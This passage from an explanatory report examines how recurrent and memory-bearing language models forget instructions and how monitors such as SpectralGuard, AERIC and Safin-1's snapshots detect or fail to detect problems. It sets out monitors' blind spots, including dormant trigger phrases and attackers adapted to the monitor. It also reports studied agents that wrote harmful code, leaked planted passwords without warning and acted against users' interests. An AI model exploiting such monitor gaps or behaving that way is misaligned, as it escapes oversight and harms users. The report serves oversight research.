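Computer code is closer to ordinary language than artificial brackets are, and a program can still count its brackets exactly. On real Python functions, as on artificial brackets, Jiang found that probe accuracy approached its maximum earlier in Pythia than in Mamba. It came within a point of the maximum 55 per cent of the way up Pythia's layers and 83 per cent of the way up Mamba's. However, most code is only shallowly nested, and a probe on Mamba's input layer already scored 82 per cent, so high accuracy on such data is weak evidence of what the later layers have computed.

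Even between artificial tasks, results don't reliably carry over. Jiang predicted how readable the state would be across the layers for three new tasks, and none of the predictions held for both Mamba and the transformer. Knowing the correct state also doesn't show how a model computes it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), transformers trained on permutations learned one of two mechanisms, and only one of them made the permutation's parity readable during the computation. Changing only the order of the training data could change which mechanism a model learned.

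In ordinary language too, the features a probe reads can differ from those the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They split the activations into dictionary features and compared the 100 that the probe weighted most with the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 12 were on both lists. Removing sets of these shared features flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features only on the probe's list and 1 per cent for random ones. The flips did not make the model more honest; in one test, 86 of 90 went from "true" to "false" regardless of the facts.

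Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba-2 on ordinary text. They selected the heads (groups of channels that share a step size) that respond most specifically to the marker at the start of a text. Disabling these heads cut successful retrievals of a planted fact from 30 out of 30 to 0. But another set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, had at least as large an effect on predictions just after the marker. An auditor who finds one set of components that matters can't assume that it is the only one, or that disabling it is the only way to change the behaviour.

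Checks such as retraining the probe after a removal, comparing with random directions, and measuring the model before training transfer well, but they require examples with known labels. An auditor can construct labelled examples for some facts, such as whether a user has revoked a permission earlier in a conversation. An intention to deceive is harder to label, because telling a model to lie provides a label only for the instruction, and a model that decides to lie without being told may represent that decision differently.

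## What a fixed-size memory forgets, and monitors that watch it

If a user revokes a permission early in a conversation, the model should still remember this thousands of tokens later. An auditor can check the transcript for the revocation, but the information in the model's recurrent state can fade or be overwritten. The model may therefore respect the revocation after 500 tokens but ignore it after 50,000, and short tests would miss this failure.

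Feng and Meng (2026) explain in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* that if two histories of the same length leave a machine in the same state, adding the same text to each will again leave it in the same state. So once a model's state no longer distinguishes "permission revoked" from "permission never revoked", the model can't recover the difference unless a later token repeats it.

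The rule applies to everything the machine carries forward, including an attention cache, so a hybrid whose cache still holds the revocation has not merged the two histories, but it could still disobey. Afendulev and colleagues found that small hybrids relied on the cache to recall an instruction about language and on the recurrent state to follow it. If permissions in long conversations work the same way, a hybrid could quote the revocation correctly while acting against it.

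### Why writing takes more memory than answering

A model that generates text has to keep its state accurate enough for every token still to come. Feng and Meng show that this can take more memory than answering questions about the future. They study a machine that observes a known random process and is always in one of $K$ states, so its memory is $\log_2 K$ bits. For some processes, about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits are enough to answer any question about the future to accuracy $\varepsilon$, while generating $T$ symbols with total error $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log(T/\varepsilon)$ bits.

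The worked example is an alarm that depends on a hidden condition. At each step, the condition has a 20 per cent chance of switching. The alarm sounds in 10 per cent of steps under one condition and 90 per cent under the other. The machine can't see the condition, so it stores a rounded estimate of how likely each condition is and updates it at every step.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every probability the machine gives must be within about 10 per cent of the true one. Answering questions is cheap because each new observation shrinks the effect of earlier rounding. If $e_t$ is the error at step $t$ and each rounding adds at most $\eta$, then

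$$e_{t+1} \le \kappa\, e_t + \eta$$

For this process, $\kappa$ is 0.6. With $\eta = 0.04$, the error is at most 0.04 after one step, 0.064 after two and 0.0784 after three, and it never exceeds 0.04 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.1. Any prediction about the future is an average over the two conditions, weighted by the estimate, so its error also stays within 0.1, however far ahead the prediction is.

At each step, a machine that generates the sequence assigns probabilities to the possible next symbols, samples one, and updates its state from its own output. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the sampled symbols' probabilities, so the errors in their logarithms add up. New symbols still improve the machine's estimate, but they can't correct the probabilities it has already used. To keep the total error within 0.1, the average error per symbol can be at most 0.001 over 100 symbols and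 0.00001 over 10,000. Smaller errors require a finer estimate, which takes more states.

| Task, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | States used | Bits used | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer any question about the future | 29 | 5 | 3 bits |
| Generate 100 symbols | 257 | 9 | 3 bits |
| Generate 10,000 symbols | 3,139 | 12 | 4 bits |

These machines work, but smaller ones may exist. The proven minimum for generating 10,000 symbols is 11 states, fewer than the 29 used to answer questions, so the table doesn't by itself prove that generation needs more memory at this length. The general theorem does prove that the memory needed grows with $T$, but Feng and Meng have matching upper and lower bounds only for processes with two hidden conditions.

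A machine that can keep private randomness does not need the extra memory. It can draw one of the two conditions at random, according to its estimate, and simulate the process from there, which takes 31 states for any length. But the transcript would no longer determine the state, so an auditor could not reconstruct it by replay. The growth with $T$ therefore applies to models that an auditor can replay.

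The growth also disappears if the permitted error is fixed per token instead of in total. Perplexity is a per-token average, so a model can have equally good perplexity at every length while the distribution of its full outputs moves further from the target distribution as they get longer.

For language models, Feng and Meng derive a lower bound on the state of a recurrent student trained to imitate a teacher model. If the teacher's next-token predictions vary in a complicated enough way, the student needs at least

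$$b \ge \frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{2cT}{\varepsilon}$$

bits, where $c$ is a constant and $d$ measures how many independent ways those predictions vary. Each doubling of the text then adds $d/2$ bits. They expect $d$ to be large but leave its value to experiment. Even if it were 10,000, a doubling would add only 5,000 bits, and at two bytes per number Mamba-2.8B's state has about 84 million. The bound therefore explains how errors build up without showing that current models are too small.

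A different result by Feng and Meng is closer to the problem of a forgotten permission. Suppose an agent may delete no more than 20 files in any 512 consecutive actions. The number of recent deletions fits in 10 bits, but to update it after each new action, the agent also has to know whether the action leaving the window was a deletion. To keep the count exact for every possible history, it needs 512 bits, one per action. If actions are equally likely to be deletions or not and a typical error of 2.5 is acceptable, 47 bits are enough. So even if a probe finds the correct count in the state at one moment, the state may not hold what the agent needs to keep the count correct.

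### Recall as texts get longer

*Safin-1* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, measures how much recall falls in trained models. It compares recurrent and attention models of about 0.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same 50 billion tokens in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. The researchers hid one or more facts in long filler texts and asked the models to recall them.

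Averaged over six such tests, Gated DeltaNet scored 35.7 per cent at 8,000 tokens, 21.7 per cent at 16,000 and 15.1 per cent at 32,000. A newer version controls the state more precisely by handling erasing and writing separately. This raised recall to 34.4 per cent at 16,000 tokens and 19.0 per cent at 32,000, but recall still fell as the text got longer.

A transformer of similar size scored 65.4 per cent at 8,000 tokens and 66.9 per cent at 16,000, then zero at 32,000. Its cache still held the whole text, so forgetting can't explain the collapse. The likely cause is its position encoding, which had to represent distances that never occurred in training. Hybrids with one attention layer for every three recurrent layers also deteriorated sharply beyond 16,000 tokens when they used this encoding. Removing it reduced the deterioration but lowered the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's score at 8,000 tokens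 from 73.6 to 61.0 per cent. Attention models therefore also need testing on long texts, although they fail for a different reason than recurrent models.

The difference also appears on real documents. Across six sets of questions about a given text, the transformer averaged 33.2 per cent and Gated DeltaNet 19.2. On one set, about details in US Food and Drug Administration documents, the transformer scored 83.7 per cent and Gated DeltaNet 31.4.

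All these tests measure whether a model can repeat something it has read, not whether it keeps following an instruction. A test of obedience would put a rule at the start, vary the amount of text before the rule becomes relevant, and check whether the model can state the rule and whether it follows it. If the model can still state the rule but no longer follows it, adding attention layers may not solve the problem.

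### A monitor for sudden forgetting

Adversarial text can also make Mamba-type models lose earlier content. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) proposes a monitor that raises an alarm when this happens. The monitor measures how strongly each layer retains its state but doesn't examine what the state contains.

SpectralGuard tracks the spectral radius of the matrix that multiplies the old state. The spectral radius is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks one particular direction. In Mamba, the spectral radius is the largest retention factor, so the lower it falls, the faster even the longest-lasting content fades. In one of Bonetto's experiments, the radius averaged 0.98 on normal prompts and 0.32 on adversarial ones. Old content shrinks to 1 per cent after about 228 tokens at 0.98, and after about four at 0.32.

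Bonetto instead gives a maximum memory length of 1.17 million tokens for a radius of 0.98. This figure doesn't follow from the paper's formula, which gives roughly 600 tokens at the error tolerance used elsewhere in the paper. To reach 1.17 million, the starting state would have to be more than $10^{10{,}000}$ times as strong as everything the model read later. The relation between radius and forgetting is still sound.

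Bonetto tested the monitor on 250 sentences from Wikipedia and 250 adversarial texts. One version uses the average radius in a single layer, and another combines measurements from all 24 layers of Mamba-130M in a simple classifier.

| Monitor | Adversarial texts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 31% | 2% |
| SpectralGuard, one layer | 70% | 67% |
| SpectralGuard, all layers | 98% | 6% |
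| SpectralGuard, all layers, attacker prepared for it | 80% | 10% |

(The last test used 200 texts.)

The single-layer version is of little use because it flags ordinary text almost as often as adversarial text. Its false-alarm rate was between 67 and 72 per cent on models from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The all-layer version works much better, but its false-alarm rate of 6 per cent is still high for a service where attacks are rare. If one text in 1,000 is adversarial, 100,000 texts would produce 98 correct alarms and about 6,000 false ones. An operator could use these alarms to choose conversations for closer inspection, but blocking every flagged text would interrupt many ordinary users.

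The classifier may also have detected unusual wording instead of memory loss, because the adversarial texts did not read like normal prose. In a related experiment on the transformer GPT-2, a control classifier that used only the wording separated the two groups perfectly. Bonetto attributes this to differences in the prompt templates and draws no conclusion about architecture from that experiment. A better test would include odd but harmless text, such as computer logs and lists of names, and measure how much each text reduces recall.

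Bonetto does offer evidence that the radius affects recall. Across 500 tests, accuracy was above 80 per cent when the radius was at least 0.95 and below 30 per cent when it was under 0.85. In another experiment, Bonetto capped the radius of a single layer at 0.99, and accuracy fell from 100 to 2 per cent. The cap changes the retention factors by at most 1 per cent, and models with a natural radius of 0.95 did well, so it is hard to see why the cap would do so much damage. Bonetto also reports that Mamba-130M solved 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, which is implausibly high for such a small model trained on general text. Someone should reproduce these accuracy figures before anyone relies on them.

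There is a theorem that the monitor will catch every attack that collapses the memory, but the theorem assumes that all such attacks lower the radius below the alarm threshold. Bonetto acknowledges that an attack might damage selected parts of the state while the radius stays normal.

The monitor can also miss ordinary forgetting. At a steady radius of 0.98, which SpectralGuard treats as healthy, less than a millionth of the old content remains after 1,000 tokens. The radius is even less informative in DeltaNet, because erasing the entry under one key leaves the directions at right angles to that key unchanged. The largest eigenvalue is therefore still 1 even when the layer erases the entry completely. A monitor for DeltaNet would have to track which keys the layer overwrites.

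Bonetto also tried the monitor on Zamba2-2.7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers. The monitor separated 125 harmless prompts from 125 adversarial ones fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.89 (a perfect detector scores 1). But the attention layers can compensate for a loss in the recurrent layers, so you can't tell from an alarm how much worse the model's answers have become. Bonetto did not test loss that builds up over hundreds of tokens, and recommends calibrating the monitor separately for dialogue, stories, code and reasoning.

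### Snapshots of earlier states

Another way to deal with forgetting is to save the state before later tokens can change it. Safin-1 is a family of models from Zhang and colleagues that does this. In the 0.8-billion-parameter experiments, each recurrent layer saves a copy of its state every 512 tokens. The recurrence then carries on as before. At each later token, the layer reads both its current state $S_t$ and a weighted selection of the saved states $A_j$:

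$$o_t = S_t q_t + \sum_j \pi_{t,j}\, A_j\, q_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the query the layer uses to read its memory, and the weights $\pi_{t,j}$ depend on how well the current token matches a short description of each snapshot. The layer can also give some or all of the weight to an empty option, which reduces or removes the snapshots' influence.

This gives the model access to content that has faded from the current state. On the six tests with hidden facts, snapshots raised Gated DeltaNet's average from 35.7 to 55.0 per cent at 8,000 tokens and from 15.1 to 31.7 per cent at 32,000. On questions about real documents, they raised it from 19.2 to 23.3 per cent, still well below the transformer's 33.2. But the memory no longer has a fixed size. A text of 128,000 tokens produces 250 snapshots in every layer that saves them. In the larger models, with 4 and 35 billion parameters, each of these layers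 reads only the four best-matching snapshots but still stores all of them.

Zhang and colleagues present Safin-1 as a step towards "Safety from Within", meaning safety that is part of the model's own computation and doesn't rely only on external filters. The snapshots of the conversation could contribute to this, as could a separate "Safety State" that the developers train in advance and add to the collection of snapshots.

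The snapshots alone made little difference to safety. Zhang and colleagues compared Safin-1 with Qwen3.5 models that had received the same further training. On five sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training), the average success rate fell from 7.25 to 6.65 per cent in the smaller model and from 6.89 to 5.89 per cent in the larger one. Jailbreaks from two of the five sets succeeded slightly more often in the larger model.

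The Safety State had a greater effect. Zhang and colleagues trained only this state, using 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies and 915 harmless requests with helpful ones. They presented each example with no preceding text, after 512 tokens of harmless conversation, and after 2,048 tokens of it. For comparison, they used the same examples to train the model with LoRA, a common method that adapts a model through small additions to its weights.

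| Model | Version | Jailbreak success | Harmless requests refused | Average on four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Without Safety State | 6.65% | 8.6% | 71.6 |
| 4B | With Safety State | 3.84% | 9.0% | 69.9 |
| 4B | With LoRA | 5.33% | 13.6% | 69.1 |
| 35B | Without Safety State | 5.89% | 17.6% | 82.1 |
| 35B | With Safety State | 2.81% | 19.6% | 78.6 |
| 35B | With LoRA | 3.04% | 27.6% | 79.4 |

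The Safety State refused fewer harmless requests than LoRA and blocked more jailbreaks, though in the larger model it blocked only 0.23 percentage points more. It also lowered the larger model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 80.1 to 74.2 per cent.

These gains come from learned parameters that are the same for every user, so they don't show that the model remembers a particular conversation better. The Safety State outlasts a conversation only in the sense that ordinary weights do. Zhang and colleagues give one score per benchmark and none by length, so the results also don't show whether protection lasts through a long text. They say they have not tested the model against tampering or against attackers who adapt to its defences, and that developers would have to prevent anyone from removing or replacing the state.

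### Whether snapshots help an auditor

Zhang and colleagues evaluate snapshots as an aid to recall, not as evidence for an audit. An auditor could nevertheless use them to investigate where a model lost an instruction. For the revoked permission, this might work as follows:

1. Train a probe on labelled conversations to detect from a layer's state whether the user has revoked the permission.
2. Apply the probe to each snapshot of the conversation under investigation. A text of 50,000 tokens has 97 snapshots per layer.
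3. Find the last snapshot in which the probe detects the revocation and the first in which it doesn't. The 512 tokens between them are the place to start looking.
4. Replay those tokens and inspect the writes and gates one by one.

The result would still need confirmation, because a probe can fail while the information survives in another form. Comparing two snapshots directly is also difficult, because subtracting one from the other mixes changes to the old content with new writes. If the first snapshot is $A_1$, the second is $A_2 = A_1 M + W$, where $M$ collects everything the gates and erasures did to the old content and $W$ is what remains of the new writes. To separate these changes, the auditor has to replay the text to get the gate values.

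Each snapshot covers the whole text up to its position, so the weights $\pi_{t,j}$ can't show exactly where the model got its information. A high weight on the snapshot at token 5,120 may mean the model is using something from token 5,000 or from token 10. An auditor could remove that snapshot and see whether the answer changes, but the neighbouring snapshots contain much of the same information. As in Jiang's experiments on removing one direction from a model's activations, an unchanged answer could mean that the model used another copy.

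An auditor who has the weights and a complete transcript can replay the session to compute the state at every token, including those at which Safin-1 saves a snapshot. The snapshots then save computing time but add no evidence. They add evidence when the transcript is incomplete, or when rounding differences matter and the auditor needs the numbers from the original run. Auditors can use them this way only if the operator exports and keeps them instead of deleting them at the end of the session.

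Snapshots also give the auditor more to examine, because a Safin-1 layer can retrieve overwritten content from an earlier snapshot. Finding no trace of a trigger phrase in the current state is therefore even weaker evidence that the phrase can't affect the model.

### What monitoring costs

Monitors can also read the activations a model already produces, without using its recurrent state. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor designed to warn of harmful replies before the harmful words appear. It reads the activations of a single layer, eight from the end. The paper calls these "hidden states", but they are not a recurrent state like Mamba's.

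At each token, AERIC reduces the activations to 128 numbers and computes three scores. The first estimates whether harmful content is about to begin. The second looks for signs of a safe or supportive reply, which should prevent alarms about sensitive but appropriate conversations. The third measures whether the reply is moving in a direction that separated unsafe from safe replies to the same prompt in training. Each score has 128 weights and an offset, so the monitor has 3 × 129 = 387 trained parameters. It adds the first and third scores, subtracts the second (with weights for the second and third), and smooths the result $g_t$ over time:

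$$m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

An alarm follows when $m_t$ exceeds a threshold.

AERIC was tested on two sets of replies whose harm is often implicit. When reading Qwen3-8B, it ranked a random harmful reply above a random safe one 71 per cent of the time on the first set and 86 per cent on the second. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate model that checks the text as it appears, did so 68 and 82 per cent of the time. The uncertainty ranges overlap on both sets, so AERIC's advantage in accuracy is tentative.

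AERIC also raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64 per cent of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, compared with 11 per cent for Qwen3Guard. This comparison favours AERIC, because its threshold was set to allow false alarms on up to 10 per cent of safe calibration examples, while Qwen3Guard used its own threshold. The test also counts alarms on harmful requests whether or not the reply is harmful. In 57.5 per cent of cases, AERIC raised the alarm within eight tokens, so it may often have been reacting to the request rather than the reply.

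AERIC's speed advantage is much clearer. For 64-token replies to HarmBench requests, it added about 29 milliseconds to a generation time of 1.2 seconds, while Qwen3Guard added 940 milliseconds.

| Method | What it reads | What the operator must provide | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralGuard | Retention factors in every recurrent layer | Access to the state update at each token | About 15% |
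| Safin-1 snapshots | Copies of the state every 512 tokens | A model built to save them, and storage that grows with the text | Not measured for auditing |
| AERIC | Activations of one layer | Access to activations, and training examples for each model | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | Written text | The text, and a second model | 79% |

These percentages come from different models and computers, so the comparison is rough. Bonetto measured SpectralGuard on Mamba-130M, where a small fixed delay makes up a large share of the total running time. The calculation itself is trivial, and Bonetto expects that building it into the code that updates the state would cut the slowdown to below 10 per cent.

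The access these methods require is a bigger obstacle for outsiders. Someone who sees only a closed model's text can run a guard like Qwen3Guard, but not SpectralGuard or AERIC. The model's developer could run those monitors and share the logs, but the outsider would have to trust that the developer ran them on the right model and included every alarm.

The AERIC paper reports tests on only two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, and makes no claim about other architectures. The earlier finding that residual-stream probes work on Mamba makes a version for recurrent models plausible, but it would need its own training and tests. It would also have a short memory, because the smoothed score $m_t$ is a recurrent state consisting of a single number with a retention factor of 0.7. The effect of a suspicious moment therefore halves about every two tokens. This suits detecting harm that is about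 to begin, but AERIC can detect a trigger phrase the model read 10,000 tokens ago only if the phrase still shows in the current activations.

SpectralGuard would not detect a dormant trigger phrase either. It raises an alarm when retention drops, but a phrase survives in the state because retention stays high, which the monitor classifies as healthy.

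## Memory that outlasts the conversation

An investigator with the weights and a full transcript can replay a session because it starts from a known state. If the model instead starts with vectors left over from earlier sessions, the transcript no longer determines the model's state. Two copies of the model can then respond differently to the same text.

### Three ways to carry vectors forward

The simplest design is to save the recurrent state at the end of one session and load it at the start of the next. For Mamba-2.8B, the saved file is about 10.5 megabytes. The model processes the two sessions as if they were one long text, so a replay requires every transcript since the state was last zero, in order.

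An operator can save a transformer's key-value cache in the same way, but this doesn't always create hidden memory. If the cache holds a fixed set of instructions and the operator also keeps their text, anyone with that text and the model's weights can recompute the cache. The cache becomes opaque when nobody has kept the text that produced it.

A saved Mamba state adds a lot of memory but very little depth. The linear updates from 1,000 sessions of 10,000 tokens combine like those of one 10-million-token text. The parallel scan needs 24 rounds for that text, compared with 14 for a single session. This small increase offers little reassurance if the operator has deleted the transcripts, because the readable steps are gone.

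Another design is a bank of stored activations. The model saves selected vectors during one run and takes them as input in a later run. A vector from the top layers can therefore re-enter at the bottom, which an ordinary transformer doesn't allow. Sheffield and colleagues describe such banks as a possible future design, since the memory features they know of in current models store text.

In the third design, the model keeps training while people use it, and its memory consists of changes to its weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that most current language models stay fixed after release because learning new tasks tends to make a model worse at old ones. If developers solve this problem, a model that was safe at release could become unsafe, either because a malicious user feeds it bad data or because it gradually unlearns its safety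 training.

### How test-time training works

Updating the weights on the text a model is currently processing is called test-time training. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, present a version called TTT-E2E. They introduce it with a transformer that has no attention layers and therefore sees only the current token. To give this model a memory, they treat the text as training data. The model predicts each token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its weights:

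$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss, which is lower when the model gave the actual token a higher probability, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose a single weight $w$ sets the model's probability that B follows A to $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 0$ this probability is 0.5. If the model then reads "A B", the gradient of the loss is −0.5, and a step with $\eta = 1$ raises $w$ to 0.5. The next time the model reads A, it gives B a probability of 0.62, because the weight still holds the update from the earlier text.

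Ordinary pre-training doesn't prepare a model for this. It finds weights that predict well as they are, while test-time training needs weights that predict well after they have changed. TTT-E2E therefore has two loops. The inner loop is the update above. The outer loop runs only while the developers train the model. It treats each training text as if a user had supplied it, lets the inner loop run through the text, and measures the average loss along the way:

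$$\frac{\ell_1(W_0) + \ell_2(W_1) + \dots + \ell_T(W_{T-1})}{T}$$

The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ to lower this loss. Because $W_{t-1}$ is itself the result of gradient steps, this requires computing gradients of gradients. In the example, the updated weight is $w_1 = w_0 + (1 - p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the starting probability. A small increase in $w_0$ raises $w_1$ by only $1 - p_0(1-p_0) = 0.75$ times as much, because a better starting prediction leads to a smaller correction. The outer loop accounts for this factor, so it can learn starting weights from which the corrections are useful.

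The full-size version works as follows:

1. The model reads the text in batches of about 1,000 tokens. Its attention layers cover only the latest 8,000 tokens, which gives it access to recent text that has not yet changed the weights.
2. After each batch, it takes one gradient step on the average loss. The step changes only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pre-training.
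3. It reads the next batch with the new weights.
4. When the model generates text, it also trains on its own output each time that output fills a batch.

Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 164 billion tokens. As texts grew to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E kept the same advantage in prediction over a transformer with full attention, while hybrids built on Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind. It also processed 128,000-token texts 2.7 times as fast as the transformer. Its main drawback is slow training, which took 3.4 times as long at 8,000 tokens, the text length developers use for most training.

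The weights can improve prediction without storing the details of the text. In three tests that hide a string in 128,000 tokens of filler, TTT-E2E found it 6, 5 and 3 per cent of the time, compared with 99, 86 and 64 per cent for full attention. TTT-E2E's attention window covers 8,000 tokens, or about 6 per cent of the total, so the model seems to have found the string only when it was still inside the window. TTT-E2E also predicts better than the transformer before the first update, when the two models differ only in their starting weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that these weights can specialise in the current text because later updates will adapt them to what follows.

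In these experiments every text starts from the same $W_0$, so the tokens and the training settings still determine the weights, and replaying the text reproduces them. TTT-E2E carries memory across sessions only if an operator keeps the updated weights. Operators have a reason to keep them, since Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot controller that improved much more when its developers let the updates accumulate than when they reset them.

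### Two views of the risk

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set no bound on the depth of a model with opaque memory, because each run can build on the stored results of earlier ones. A bound in terms of the number of runs is possible, but they expect it to be too high to offer any assurance. If the memory is readable, it adds no depth.

Sheffield and colleagues reach a similar result by measuring the longest chain of opaque memories. By this measure, a chain of 1,000 runs is as deep as 1,000 latent reasoning steps within one session. They are still somewhat less worried about the memory bank, because each pass through its loop takes much longer.

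Sheffield and colleagues also count test-time training as adding depth. In principle, a model's weights could be arranged so that each update carries information from the last layer back to the first, and it is hard to rule this out in advance for a particular scheme. But they consider the simplest form, dynamic evaluation, much less dangerous than a model that feeds its vectors back at every step. Dynamic evaluation only applies ordinary next-token training to the text, and the developers never send gradients through the updates. Because nothing in training directly teaches the model to store useful information in its weights for later, Sheffield and colleagues think a definition that exempts this form could be reasonable.

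They would not extend the exemption to TTT-E2E. Its outer loop sends gradients through many successive updates and rewards any change to the weights that helps with later text. If storing hidden intermediate results helped, this training could teach the model to do so. Their concern is based on the training method, not on observing a model that reasons this way.

The structure of TTT-E2E limits how far such reasoning could go. A text of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. Each update can carry information down through the last quarter of the blocks, and the next batch can carry it back up through the same quarter. If a backward pass through a layer is about as deep as a forward pass, 128 updates add roughly 128 × ½ = 64 full passes through the model. A model that fed its last vector back at every token would add about 128,000 passes, or 2,000 times as many. This supports Sheffield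 and colleagues' view of TTT-E2E as resembling a latent reasoning loop that runs only occasionally. But the limit applies to a single text, and if the operator keeps the updated weights, the chain of passes gets longer with every session.

Sheffield and colleagues also discuss exempting slow opaque loops, such as those that run once a day or once a week, from their definition. They already exclude a company's training between sessions, because it seems separate from the model's own reasoning. A slow loop makes it hard for a model to work through a plan with thousands of hidden steps, and it gives people time to test the model between steps. Their main definition still includes slow loops, because they find it alarming to train a model to store and retrieve information that people can't understand.

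Exempting slow loops makes sense when measuring hidden reasoning, but not when testing for hidden memory, because a model needs only one write and one read, months apart, to act on something it saw in an earlier session. Evaluators would still have to test for this, even in a model with a low official depth.

### Tests that always start fresh

Suppose that an event which makes a model misbehave occurs in 1 of 10,000 histories, where a history is everything the model has processed before the moment of the test. The chance that $n$ independent test sessions include the event at least once is

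$$1 - (1 - p)^n = 1 - 0.9999^{2000} \approx 0.18$$

for $p = 1/10{,}000$ and $n = 2{,}000$. Even a team that runs 2,000 sessions therefore has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing the event. It would need about 30,000 sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Meanwhile, a service with a million users would have about 100 users with such a history.

This calculation assumes that each test session can contain the event. If the model has to read something in one session and can act on it only in a later one, testers can't find the problem with sessions that start from a blank memory, however many they run. They have to build histories, which are series of sessions in which memory carries over. If each history takes 50 sessions, 2,000 sessions produce only 40 histories. If the event occurs in 1 of 10,000 such histories, the chance that the tests include it falls to 0.4 per cent.

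A transformer with a long context has the same coverage problem, and so does an agent that keeps written notes. But testers can search all users' notes for anything suspicious instead of waiting for a random test to include a dangerous note. They can then paste what they find into a fresh copy of the agent and see what it does. Testers can't recognise a suspicious stored vector by reading it. They could search the vectors with a probe, but they would first need labelled examples of what they were looking for.

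The problem also affects certification. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent can pass an audit and later behave differently because of updates, new tools or changes by its developers. Somebody therefore has to monitor it over time and decide when it has changed enough to need a new assessment. Accumulated memory is another reason to do this, and it can change an agent without anyone deciding to change it.

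### What happens when agents age

Researchers have begun to compare agents that have accumulated memory with fresh copies. The results show that a fresh agent's safety score can poorly predict how safely the same agent behaves after use. The agents in the main studies store readable memories, so the results don't show how agents with opaque memory would behave.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies it had learned, while its weights stayed the same. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without these strategies in its prompt. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without them and 54.4 per cent with them. It produced the harmful code for 0.6 per cent of requests without them and 20.6 per cent with them. The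 comparison doesn't show whether the content of the strategies was responsible, because any long block of coding advice might have made the agent more willing to write code. An agent given unrelated advice of the same length would have been a useful control.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They gave leading models records of which past actions had earned good feedback, then presented a new case in which the same action would be harmful. One medical agent, for example, told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the models chose actions that matched past successes but went against the interests of the user or the business.

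They also tested models that had updated their own weights by training on tasks they had generated, and all of these models became less safe. For two of them, the researchers measured safety every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found a gradual decline. Of these results, this is the closest to memory stored in weights, but these models were learning to solve coding tasks, whereas a model using TTT-E2E learns to predict the text it is reading.

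A rise in failures over time can have causes other than memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from an employee of the energy company Enron, dating from before its collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated, but they also did so for an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

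To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues reset the assistant, replayed the first part of a history, and then asked a fixed set of 40 questions without letting it save anything new. They repeated this with longer and longer parts of the history. They counted a failure only if an assistant without memory handled the same question safely and the unsafe content came from the stored material. None of the histories contained an attack.

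Besides the Enron emails, the researchers used two artificial histories of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On these, failure rates rose to between 30 and 50 per cent for designs that search widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent for a design that keeps only recent messages. Most of the upward trend remained when the researchers shuffled the histories, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

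These percentages don't estimate how often such failures happen in practice. The researchers chose questions that had already caused a failure in a pilot run, and an automated judge overcounted failures. When a person checked 855 of the judge's comparisons, only 81 of the 161 failures it had attributed to memory were real. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rate equally at every memory size and so can't create the trend. That is plausible for some of the errors, but a fuller memory also gives the judge more material to misread. Human checks at each memory size would show whether the errors do raise the rate equally.

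A second experiment did not use the judge. The researchers placed fake passwords in the files of two tool-using agents, OpenClaw and SecLaw, and checked whether the passwords appeared anywhere in the agents' output. Before each of 20 tasks, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer work. Password exposure increased with memory size in all seven combinations of agent and language model tested. With GPT-5.4, it reached 10 per cent on OpenClaw (2 of 20 tasks) and 30 per cent on SecLaw (6 of 20). No agent warned the user. The exact rates are uncertain with so few tasks, but the consistent increase is hard to attribute to chance.

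*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design for web and household agents whose underlying model stays fixed. *MemEvoBench* (2026) instead starts with an agent whose memory has already gone wrong and removes that memory, which makes attacks succeed substantially less often. This result and the paired tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues are good evidence that the memory itself causes part of the problem.

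### Keeping the state under control

**Logging the full history.** Replay can work across sessions if the operator keeps every transcript since the last reset, along with the order of the sessions and the version of the weights used in each. If users share a memory, the auditor needs all their transcripts. The text takes up little space compared with saved copies of the state. For sessions of 10,000 tokens, at four bytes per token and two bytes per stored number, the sizes are roughly as follows:

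| What the operator keeps | Per session | After 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
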